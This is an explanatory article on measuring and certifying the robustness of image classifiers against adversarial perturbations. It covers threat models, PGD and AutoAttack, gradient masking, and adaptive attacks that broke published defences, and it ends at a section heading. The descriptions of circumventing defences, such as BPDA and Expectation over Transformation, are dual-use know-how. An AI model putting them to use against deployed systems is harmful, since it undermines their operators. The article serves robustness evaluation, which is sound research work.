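# Testing and Verification as Measures of How Easily a Model's Output Can Be Changed

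## What is being measured when we ask how easily a model's output can be changed?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this by computing a score for every label and choosing the highest. The usual test of a classifier is to count how often it is right on unaltered inputs. Many networks do very well on this test but can still be fragile. Szegedy and colleagues discovered that a change to an image too small for a person to see can produce a completely wrong answer, as Li, Li and colleagues recount in *Security Matters* (2018). Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example or, in the language of proof, a counterexample. A model is robust to the extent that no such inputs exist within some agreed limit.

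One can measure a model's robustness by attacking it, which means searching for a change to its input that flips the label, or by trying to prove that no such change exists. Both methods require a precise definition of robustness, but *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) found numerous notions of robustness in use, some only implicit, and no systematic comparison between them.

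Most of these notions rest on the margin: the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. If a network gives a picture of a cat 4.1 for "cat", 2.6 for "dog" and −3.0 for "truck", the margin is 1.5. An alteration that raises "dog" or lowers "cat" shrinks it, and the label flips when it reaches zero. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, express the robustness of a network f, at an input x with true label y, through the smallest margin that any allowed change can produce:

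min over x′ in B(x, ε) of min over i ≠ y of [ f_y(x′) − f_i(x′) ]

Here B(x, ε) is the perturbation set, which contains all the allowed changed versions of x. If the minimum is above zero, the network is robust at x. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, which means roughly that every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used attacks that try to minimize this same difference of scores. An attack therefore searches for an input in B(x, ε) that lowers the difference to zero, while a proof must show that no such input exists.

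### Which changes count as allowed

A threat model states in advance what an attacker wants, what the attacker knows and which changes the attacker may make. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls these goals, knowledge and capabilities, and warns that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to falsify. The goal may be any wrong label or one particular label. A malware author, for example, wants the classifier to label the malware benign, and may have no use for the opposite mistake. A white-box attacker knows the model and all its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and read its outputs, perhaps with a little extra information. The paper recommends assuming full knowledge, following the principle in cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret.

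The attacker's capabilities determine the perturbation set. For images, researchers usually allow every input within a distance ε of the original, and they mostly use the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A common setting is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255. Computers store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale it to run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 is eight steps, or about 3% of the range. Every value in the picture can change by up to eight steps at the same time, and each can go up or down independently of the others. For example, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

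An ℓ2 limit instead restricts the combined size of the changes across the whole input. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, includes a setting with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 on 32×32 colour images, each made up of 3,072 numbers. Within that limit, an attacker could change one number by half its range or change every number by little more than two steps out of 255. For comparison, changing all 3,072 numbers by eight steps gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. Li and colleagues say ℓ∞ is preferred for images because changes to individual pixels add up in the ℓ2 distance, so the same ℓ2 distance means something different at each resolution, while a cap on each pixel means the same thing at all of them. A separate objection is that either distance may not match what people would regard as the same picture.

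Two collections of images recur throughout this literature. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28×28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, each 32×32 pixels, in ten classes such as automobiles and trucks. Even with images this small, nobody can check every allowed change one by one, because a single MNIST image has over 10²⁰⁰ neighbours, according to Mu and Lim (2025) in *Get Global Guarantees*. Many of the models that researchers test on these collections come from adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulated this training as a contest between searching for the allowed change to each training image that most increases the model's error and adjusting the model to reduce its error on the changed image.

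### A network small enough to solve by hand

For a real network the smallest margin is usually out of reach, so it helps to have a toy for which one can work it out exactly. Let a network have two inputs, x1 and x2, and let its margin be

m(x) = 1 − max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x1 − x2).

The function max(0, ·), called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It is a standard component of real networks. The starting input is (0, 0), where the margin is 1. Each coordinate may change by up to ε in either direction (an ℓ∞ limit), so the perturbation set is a square with sides of length 2ε.

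To find the lowest margin on that square, we can check four cases, because each ReLU is either on, when the sum inside it is positive, or off.

- With both off, the margin stays at 1.
- With both on, the margin is 1 − (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 1 − 2·x1. The x2 terms cancel, and since x1 is at most ε, the margin is at least 1 − 2ε.
- With only max(0, x1 + x2) on, the margin is 1 − x1 − x2. Neither input exceeds ε, so the margin is again at least 1 − 2ε.
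- With only max(0, x1 − x2) on, the margin is 1 − x1 + x2. Since x1 is at most ε and x2 at least −ε, the same bound holds.

Both units are on at the point (ε, 0), so the margin there is exactly 1 − 2ε. This equals the bound, which makes it the smallest margin on the square. It is zero at ε = 0.5, so the flip distance, the size of the smallest change that flips the label, is exactly 0.5.

The ℓ2 distance is the same here, since (0.5, 0) is also the nearest flipping point in a straight line. Under ℓ∞, it ties with every other point on the right-hand edge of the square, from (0.5, −0.5) to (0.5, 0.5), since they all have a margin of zero.

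### Four answers to one question

"How easily can this network's output be changed?" has at least four different answers, and people often confuse them.

One quantity is whether any change within ε flips the model's label. For the toy network, none does at ε = 0.4, but at least one does at ε = 0.6. The answer depends only on the model, the starting input and the perturbation set, not on any attacker. Averaging over a test set gives robust accuracy, the true share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. An input counts only if the model's original answer is right. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on this requirement, and some accept any change of label as an adversarial example even if the original answer was wrong.

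The flip distance is more informative than the existence of a flip at a single ε, because it determines whether a flip exists at every ε. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) formally defines it as "pointwise robustness", the smallest ε at which the model stops being robust at a given input. The paper builds two statistics on it. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose flip distance is at most ε, and adversarial severity is the average flip distance among those inputs. Severity is useful because two models may fail on equally many images while one of them fails at far smaller changes. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes searching for the closest input that alters the prediction from searching for the allowed input that does the most damage. The first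 search corresponds to the flip distance and the second to the smallest margin. Once a way of measuring distance is chosen, the flip distance, like the existence of a flip, is a fact about the model and the input.

The flip probability is the chance that a randomly drawn change flips the label, so defining it also requires specifying how the change is drawn. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) proposed this measure partly because the flip distance conveys little about how common adversarial examples are. One isolated flip at a distance of 0.1 and a dense region of flips starting at 0.1 give the same flip distance. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also makes the distribution of changes part of its definition. In the toy network, the choice of distribution can reduce the flip probability to zero. At ε = 0.6, drawing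 points evenly from the square sometimes flips the label, but drawing only points where x1 is zero or negative never does, because the margin there stays at 0.4 or above.

Webb and colleagues treat a flip probability of exactly zero as the counterpart of a verified network, which is nearly right. The exception is a network whose flips cover no area. At ε = 0.5, all of the toy network's flips lie on one edge of the square, so a uniform draw hits one with probability zero. This exception is narrow, because if the margin is continuous and falls below zero anywhere in the square, a patch of flips surrounds that point and a uniform draw has a positive chance of landing in it.

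In practice, the greater danger is mistaking a small probability of failure for zero. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly. When Casadio and colleagues sampled changes at random, their networks appeared to satisfy one definition of robustness 100% of the time and another more than 98% of the time. They called these results deceptive and did not discuss those experiments in detail.

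The last quantity is the effort an attacker needs to find a flip, measured in queries or computing time. It depends as much on the attacker's knowledge, algorithm and hardware as on the model. Casadio and colleagues distinguish this effort from the chance that an ordinary user encounters a violation. They see no fixed relationship between the two, since an attack may succeed where random sampling fails, and vice versa. Uesato and colleagues define "obscurity" as the gap between the worst loss that any allowed change could cause, averaged over inputs, and the loss that a particular attack causes. A model with high obscurity is hard to attack in that way but not robust, because it has many adversarial examples that the attack fails to find.

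Researchers disagree about whether the effort an attack takes should count towards robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) firmly argues that it should not. If two defences are equally robust and an attack takes one second on one and ten seconds on the other, the paper says, robustness "has not increased". *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) includes computational effort in its definition of an attacker's capability, alongside knowledge and constraints, because real attacks and defences require resources. Mądry and colleagues point out that cryptography has long limited the computing power of the attackers it considers. Effort does matter to an operator who expects only poorly equipped attackers. But a better algorithm can suddenly make an attack much easier without any change to the model,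 and that seems reason enough to report effort separately and leave it out of the definition of robustness.

### What testing and proof each bound

*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) defines testing as evaluating a system under several conditions and watching for defects, and verification as making a convincing case that it will behave correctly across a very wide variety of situations. Goodfellow and Papernot recall Edsger Dijkstra's remark about ordinary software, that testing shows the presence of bugs but never their absence. An engineer whose tests find n failing inputs knows only that at least n inputs fail. A security guarantee requires an upper limit on the number of failing inputs, which testing cannot provide because an attacker can send an input the engineer never tried.

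They concluded that "we should verify, but so far we only know how to test," which was a fair description of the field in 2017. The first verification system they cited had handled only networks with a single hidden layer and fewer than a dozen hidden units, and they considered the newer systems immature. They also thought testing was enough for the moment, because attacks easily exposed the flaws in the models of the day. Verifiers have since become good enough to produce useful figures for some image classifiers, but the logic of the two bounds has not changed.

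One can see that logic by sorting the images of a test set. Suppose a verifier is sound, meaning that it never declares an input robust when a counterexample exists. Every correctly classified image for which it finds a proof then has no counterexample, so that image belongs to the set that makes up robust accuracy. Now take any image in that set. No allowed change flips its label, so an attack that keeps to allowed changes must fail on it, and the image also belongs to the set that survives the attack. Each set lies inside the next. Dividing their sizes by the number of test images gives

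certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The argument requires a sound verifier and the same test images and perturbation set throughout. It does not depend on how clever the attack is or how the verifier works. The direction of the bounds can be confusing because Goodfellow and Papernot count failures, while the inequality is written in terms of successes, so a lower bound on failures is an upper bound on accuracy. The same reasoning applies to the flip distance for a single image. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) states that attacks find upper bounds on that distance and verification procedures establish lower bounds.

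How tightly the inequality bounds robust accuracy depends on the model. Melis and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network so that its robustness would be easy to prove. At ε = 8/255, its certified accuracy was 35.84% and its accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong and widely used suite of attacks, was 36.69%, so its robust accuracy on those images is known to within one percentage point. They had first produced another network of the same design by adversarial training, which kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack. They estimated its certified accuracy at roughly zero, after the verifier failed to prove any of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. Its robust accuracy could therefore be higher or lower than that of the first network.

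Published figures also need care because "robust accuracy" can refer to any of the three terms in the inequality. *VanillaBench* uses it for accuracy under AutoAttack, and reports 75.28% at 8/255 for one leading CIFAR-10 model. The model's true robust accuracy may be lower. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses the term for the share of inputs that a verifier certifies, and notes that this share reflects the verifier's tightness as well as the model's true robustness. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, defines "adversarial accuracy" as the share of inputs that truly are robust, but estimates it by running attacks.

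The inequality holds exactly for the tested images, but the measured figures are only estimates for other images. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) proves that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy against any attacker who respects the distance limit. The theorem concerns the whole distribution of inputs, while in practice we can only measure a sample. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is around half a percentage point, which is small but comparable to the gap between the two figures for the easily certified network above.

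The upper bound depends on which attack is run, the lower bound depends on how well the model suits the verifier, and a ranking of models by accuracy under attack need not match their ranking by robust accuracy. Mu and Lim argue that, because the gap between the bounds is often large, the two figures offer limited insight into true robustness. This is clearly true of Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained network, but the argument is much less convincing for their network trained for certification, where the two bounds are nearly equal.

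## What does an attack show, and when does a failed attack mislead?

An attack on a classifier is a search for an allowed change to the input that flips the label. Most random changes fail, so an attacker with white-box access usually follows the gradient, a list of numbers giving, for each input value, the rate at which some quantity would rise if that value rose slightly. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust a network's parameters, but an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image.

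The attacker tries to raise a loss, which measures how wrong the model is and is most commonly cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. The scores are turned into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The simplest attack of this family, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step, adding ε to every input value whose gradient is positive and subtracting ε from every value whose gradient is negative. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on it alone, because its inventors meant it to illustrate how nearly linear neural networks are, and many defences stop it almost completely.

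### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry and colleagues give the step for an ℓ∞ limit as

x_next = Π[ x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)) ]

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient, α the step size and Π the projection, which returns a point to the perturbation set if it has left. The whole attack runs as follows.

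1. Pick a random starting point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every input value by α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Project. Under ℓ∞ this means cutting back any value that has moved more than ε from its original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then restart from a new random point.

The attack succeeds on an image if any of these runs finds a flip. Under ℓ∞, each value can change by up to ε regardless of the others, so it makes sense to use only the sign of the gradient and move even values with little influence as far as allowed. Suppose a red value was originally 120, ε is eight colour steps and α is two. If the random start puts the value at 125, it can rise to 127 and then to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. The method needs inputs that can change by tiny amounts, such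 as pixel values, rather than words.

A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a point, and the loss may have many separate peaks. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The peaks it found were about as far apart as randomly chosen points, but their heights were nearly the same, with no outliers. The group conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks, in which case robustness against PGD would be good evidence of robustness against all such attacks. They acknowledged that there might still be isolated higher peaks that gradient-based attacks would miss.

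The toy network with margin m(x) = 1 − max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x1 − x2) allows both a successful attack and a failed one. At ε = 0.6 its smallest margin is 1 − 2ε = −0.2, so counterexamples exist. Suppose an attacker lowers the margin directly, moving each input by 0.2 per step, and starts from (−0.2, 0.3), where the margin is 0.9. Only the first ReLU is on there, so raising either input lowers the margin. The first step reaches (0, 0.5), where the margin is 0.5. The next would reach (0.2, 0.7), but projection onto the square brings it back to (0.2, 0.6), where the margin is 0.2. Two more steps lead to (0.4, 0.6), with margin 0, and (0.6, 0.6), with margin −0.2. This last point is one of several in the square that tie for the smallest margin.

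If the attack starts anywhere with x1 ≤ −|x2|, both ReLUs are off, the margin is flat at 1 and the gradient is zero, so the attack never moves. This region is the left one of the four triangles formed by the square's diagonals, so a random start lands in it a quarter of the time. From every other start, the attack reaches a margin of −0.2. Ten independent restarts all stall with probability 0.25¹⁰, about one in a million. But the unaltered input (0, 0) is at the tip of the flat triangle, where standard software also computes a gradient of zero. An attack that always started there would fail at every ε, however many steps it took.

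We can draw and measure the flat region when there are two inputs, but not when there are 3,072. With that many inputs, someone who watches ten runs fail doesn't know whether a quarter of all starting points stall or nearly all of them do.

### Searching for the smallest change

PGD fixes ε in advance and looks for any flip within it. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed attacks that look for the smallest change that works. In the description by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, such an attack maximizes

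L(x′, y) − λ · ‖x′ − x‖

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change and λ acts as a price on size. At a high price the attack keeps the change small and may fail to flip the label. At a low price it flips the label with a larger change than necessary. A binary search finds the price at which the attack just succeeds: raise λ after each success, lower it after each failure.

The distance the attack returns for each image is an upper bound on that image's flip distance. For the toy network, a perfect run would return 0.5. On real networks, we can check how close such attacks come to the exact value only where an exact calculation is feasible. Carlini and colleagues point out that sorting the distances for a whole test set gives accuracy under attack at every ε from one round of attacks. The obvious way to do this with PGD is to run it again for each ε.

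### AutoAttack

PGD requires the user to choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and a poor choice makes a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. They found that with a fixed step size, the loss stops rising after a few iterations, so running more iterations does not necessarily make the attack stronger.

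We can reproduce the problem with cross-entropy using the cat picture whose scores were 4.1 for "cat", 2.6 for "dog" and −3.0 for "truck". Multiplying every score this network produces by 100 leaves the highest score on each image the highest, so no label changes and the model is exactly as robust as before. But the probability of "dog" for this picture falls from about 18% to about 10⁻⁶⁵. Every term in the cross-entropy gradient is proportional to the probability of a wrong label, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds a number that small to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein divided the scores of a published CIFAR-10 model by up to 1,000, and PGD went from ineffective to much more accurate.

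Their replacement loss is the margin, with its sign reversed, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For the cat picture this gives −1.5/7.1, or about −0.21, whether or not anyone has multiplied the scores by 100. AutoAttack, the suite they built, combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy starts with a step size of 2ε. At set points in its 100 iterations (after 22, 41, 57 and so on) it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far.
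- Auto-PGD with the new loss aims at particular wrong labels, with one run for each of nine. On CIFAR-10 that is all of them.
- FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary, looks for the smallest change that flips the label, again with nine targets.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and watches the scores, with a budget of 5,000 queries.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. If all four fail, the image has withstood 1,900 gradient-based iterations and 5,000 queries.

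Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, taken from recent papers. For 48 of them, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, the original figure was 0.03 points lower, but it came from an attack that used 180 restarts and far more computation. Some of the corrections reversed rankings. The reported accuracy of one newer defence was 68.7%, compared with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, but AutoAttack reduced these figures to 36.45% and 44.04% respectively.

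Using varied attacks seems to have mattered as much as using strong ones. One model kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under Auto-PGD with the other loss. Each of the four attacks in the suite fell well short of the best one on at least one model. The largest gap was 89 percentage points for the cross-entropy attack, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for the targeted Auto-PGD. Using any of the first three alone would have greatly overstated the robustness of at least one model.

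### Ways of scoring ease of attack

The usual score is the attack's success rate at a fixed ε, or equivalently the model's remaining accuracy. When several attacks are available, Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each image, because two attacks with the same average success rate may succeed on different images. Each model then has one figure, so there is no need to report that model A resists attack X better while model B resists attack Y better.

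When an attack can change a picture by any amount, the natural score is the size of the change. Such an attack should always succeed eventually, if only by turning the picture into one of something else, so its success rate gives no information about the model. Carlini and colleagues suggest reporting the mean or median distance between the original and changed pictures.

An attack's effort can be measured in steps or queries, and the numbers vary widely. For CIFAR-10 or ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) with a perturbation limit of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues say white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, while black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. They see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. A query count is more meaningful when the attacker must use someone else's system, because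 its operator can limit queries or notice them.

Computing time is the least stable measure because it depends so heavily on the attack algorithm. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) introduces an attack, BETA, that gets almost the same results on leading models in 30 steps as AutoAttack does in many more.

Implementations of the same attack can differ in strength. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compares 102 attack implementations on nine networks and scores each by how closely it matches the best result any of them achieved. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) identifies a fault that could produce errors of this sort. The PGD code in the four most-used Python libraries returned the last point of a run even when only an earlier point had flipped the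 label, discarding a successful counterexample. One of the four was CleverHans, which Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot had helped create as a remedy for weak implementations. In 2017 they wrote that high accuracy against its attacks "conclusively shows that the defense is strong", a claim that would have been too optimistic even if the code had been correct.

### Gradient masking

A model's gradients are masked when counterexamples exist but the gradients don't help an attack find them. The flat triangle in the toy network is a small accidental case, and multiplying all the scores by 100 creates a severe one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences depended on masked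 gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, within the threat model each paper had stated.

Some defences masked their gradients by including an operation with no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 at ten levels becomes 1111110000. A small change to the colour usually leaves the row unchanged, which makes the gradient zero. Athalye and his co-authors ran the real network forwards to get its output, but replaced the encoding with a smooth function of similar shape when computing the gradient. They called this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The resulting gradients are slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack. At a distance of 0.031 (about 8/255), the encoding's designers had reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and 80% with it. The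 new attack reduced these to 0% and 30%, and the 30% was lower than the accuracy of adversarial training without the encoding.

Other defences added randomness. One randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw was a poor guide to the next. Its designers had called an attack over many draws "computationally impossible", but averaging the gradient over a sample of draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation, reduced accuracy on images the model had originally classified correctly from 32.8% to 0.0%. Another defence, PixelDefend, cleaned each image with a generative model before classifying it, which made the computation so deep that gradients vanished during backpropagation. The attackers used BPDA to bypass the cleaning step when computing gradients, and accuracy fell from the claimed 46% to 9%.

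The two defences that withstood the attacks were adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues proposed it, and a close relative. The first kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 0.031, and the second kept 15% at about half that distance. Since the study covered every paper of its kind at one conference, seven out of nine is a fair estimate of how common the problem was that year.

### Fitting the attack to the defence

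An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence, with full knowledge of how it works. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of researchers who included one when proposing a defence rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. This shows that an evaluation can include an adaptive attack and still greatly overstate a defence's robustness. It does not imply that every defence of the period was broken, because they chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas and left out near-duplicates.

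The clearest case of a misleading failed attack is k-winners-take-all, a defence that breaks gradients on purpose. In each layer of the network it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values are kept, and the scores jump. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the margin along a line near an ordinary image and found plateaus separated by sudden drops. On a plateau the gradient is correct but useless to an attacker, because it doesn't reflect the drop nearby. The defence's designers had run PGD for 20 to 40 steps, as well as attacks transferred from a separately trained copy, and reported 50.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the slope on a larger scale by averaging over 20,000 random points around the current image at each step. After 100 such steps the accuracy was 0.16%.

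An attack can fail because it has the wrong goal, even when the gradients are fine. Another of the thirteen defences tried to detect counterexamples by adding noise to each input and checking whether the scores shifted suspiciously. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks, and nothing in their evaluation looked obviously wrong. But PGD pushes the wrong label's score abnormally high, and Carlini and Wagner's attack stops abnormally close to the point where the label flips, so a detector can recognize the output of either. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught at most 17% of these images, and none after the attack was further adjusted for the noise.

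"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This conflicts with the purpose of AutoAttack less than it seems to, because Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence, and the public ranking that uses it also accepts results from adaptive attacks.

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models by the lowest accuracy anyone has reported for them at 8/255. Its rules, described in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), exclude models that have zero gradients, have random components or run an optimization loop on each input, because no standard attack deals reliably with any of these. It also raises a warning when Square Attack, which runs last, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieve. In April 2026 the top model had an accuracy of 73.71%. It was adversarially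 trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the usual ones. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the same model first, and *VanillaBench* (July 2026) counts 98 robust models in the table, none published after 2024.

Even with those exclusions, adapted attacks have lowered several entries a good deal:

| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known accuracy | What lowered it | Lowest known accuracy of the network underneath |
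|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with BPDA | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 72.08% | 68.94% | Auto-PGD with BPDA | 71.07% |
| Neural-ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% | Counterexamples carried over from the network underneath | 66.56% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | Square Attack with 30 restarts | not applicable |

In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) insert an operation into a trained network that replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. They add it after training because its gradient is zero wherever it replaces a value, which also hinders an attacker who follows gradients. They measured robustness with AutoAttack and its components, but the figures were lower once somebody used BPDA to get around the operation. A simpler attack broke the neural-ODE defence,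 which computes part of its output by solving a differential equation. It attacked the ordinary network the defence was built on and reused the results.

In the first three rows, a defence seemed to improve an existing network by one to five points, but under an adapted attack it scored lower than that network. These results remove the evidence that the defences helped, but they do not prove that the defences did harm, because all of the figures are upper bounds. RobustBench's automatic warning appears on the neural-ODE and k-winners-take-all entries but not on either MeanSparse entry, where gradient-free search found no sign of a problem.

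*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the field as still in a cycle of new defences and adaptive attacks that break them. Adversarial training remains the main exception, though it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and protects poorly against kinds of change the training did not include.

### Signs that an attack is weak

A failed attack may reflect a fault in the attack, so researchers have collected tests that a sound evaluation should pass. For example, the success rate should never fall as the limit ε grows, because every change within 4/255 is also within 8/255. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give the same answer for every image, so its accuracy can't exceed random guessing. If the model scores higher than that under attack, the attack has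 missed counterexamples. With no limit, the success rate should reach 100%.

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if random sampling, a gradient-free search or counterexamples transferred from another model work better than a gradient attack, the gradient attack is weaker than it could be. Thermometer encoding showed this symptom before anyone broke the defence. Examples transferred from another network cut its accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own white-box attack cut it only to 80%. In Croce and Hein's tests of k-winners-take-all, accuracy was 32.34% under the best gradient attack and 20.44% under the black-box Square Attack. Attacks with many steps should also outperform single-step attacks. Carlini and colleagues add that doubling the iterations should make no difference, that evaluators should try at least ten random starts, and that the attack should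 succeed on the model with the defence removed.

We can apply these checks to the toy network, with PGD always starting from (0, 0). Raising ε to 100 still produces no flip, which shows that the attack is failing. Random sampling at ε = 0.6 also shows this, because it finds flips that PGD missed. But doubling the iterations changes nothing, because the gradient is zero at the starting point and PGD never moves. Someone who ran only that check would wrongly conclude that the attack was as strong as it could be.

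Pintor and colleagues turned such checks into six automatic indicators. Some detect gradients that are zero or that change greatly under noise. Others detect runs that were still improving when they stopped, or counterexamples that were found and then lost. One flags attacks that fail even with no limit on the change, as happens on the toy network. The group tested the indicators on seven defences whose original evaluations had been wrong, and showed that following them would have led to correct results.

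Passing every check is still weak evidence. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to the habit of treating five of these symptoms, listed in the 2018 study, as a sufficient test. Some defences with random noise mask their gradients without showing the expected signs. The 2018 list came with a warning that it might not cover every case, and Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist neither necessary nor sufficient. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may exist even if no indicator fires.

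### How much a failed attack is worth

Given this history, the next attack may always succeed where the last one failed, but a successful attack is conclusive. It produces an input that anyone can check by measuring its distance from the original and running the model on it. This check doesn't depend on any assumption about the attack, and no later discovery can undo the result. The statement "at most 44.04% of these images are robust" is therefore as certain as anything in this subject.

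The objection is stronger for the images that survive, but some failed attacks are better evidence than others. A failed attack is stronger evidence that no flips exist if it would have been likely to find one that did. Suppose an analyst at ε = 0.6 knows that a network is either the toy network or one with no flips, and considers the two equally likely. After one failed PGD run from a random start, the chance that flips exist drops from 50% to 20%, because a single run misses them a quarter of the time. After ten such failures, it is about one in a million. If every run starts from (0, 0), the chance stays at 50% however many runs fail, because that attack would fail on either network.

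Nobody can calculate the chance of a miss for a real network. The best substitute is a record of what later attacks achieved, and RobustBench offers a rough one. In its April 2026 table, 16 of the 98 models have a lowest known accuracy below their AutoAttack figure. The gap exceeds one percentage point only for the four models listed above, all of which contain an unusual component that interferes with gradients. This record somewhat overstates AutoAttack's reliability, because nobody may have tried a tailored attack on many of the other models.

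Mądry and colleagues' network is a better test because they published a version of it as an open challenge, and researchers routinely try new attacks on it. By the time Croce and colleagues described RobustBench, the best and second-best attacks on the CIFAR-10 challenge differed by only 0.03 points. The version in the RobustBench table had 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack in 2020, and that was still its lowest known accuracy in April 2026. Years of failed attempts by motivated researchers are good evidence that few of the surviving images have counterexamples that known methods can find. A new defence that only its designers have attacked lacks comparable evidence, even if its reported accuracy is higher.

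## How does a verifier prove that no allowed change flips the label?

A verifier computes a lower bound on the margin that holds for every input in the perturbation set, instead of trying inputs one at a time. If that bound is above zero, no allowed change flips the label.

The bound doesn't have to equal the true minimum. The toy network, with margin m(x) = 1 − max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x1 − x2), has a smallest margin of 0.2 at ε = 0.4, but proving that the margin stays above 0.01 would also show that no allowed change flips the label.

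A verifier's run can end with a proof, a counterexample, or no answer. It gives no answer if time runs out, or if its lower bound is negative but it has found no real input that flips the label. A complete verifier always reaches a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. An incomplete verifier may leave some inputs unsettled however long it runs, but it is usually much faster.

### Why the problem is hard

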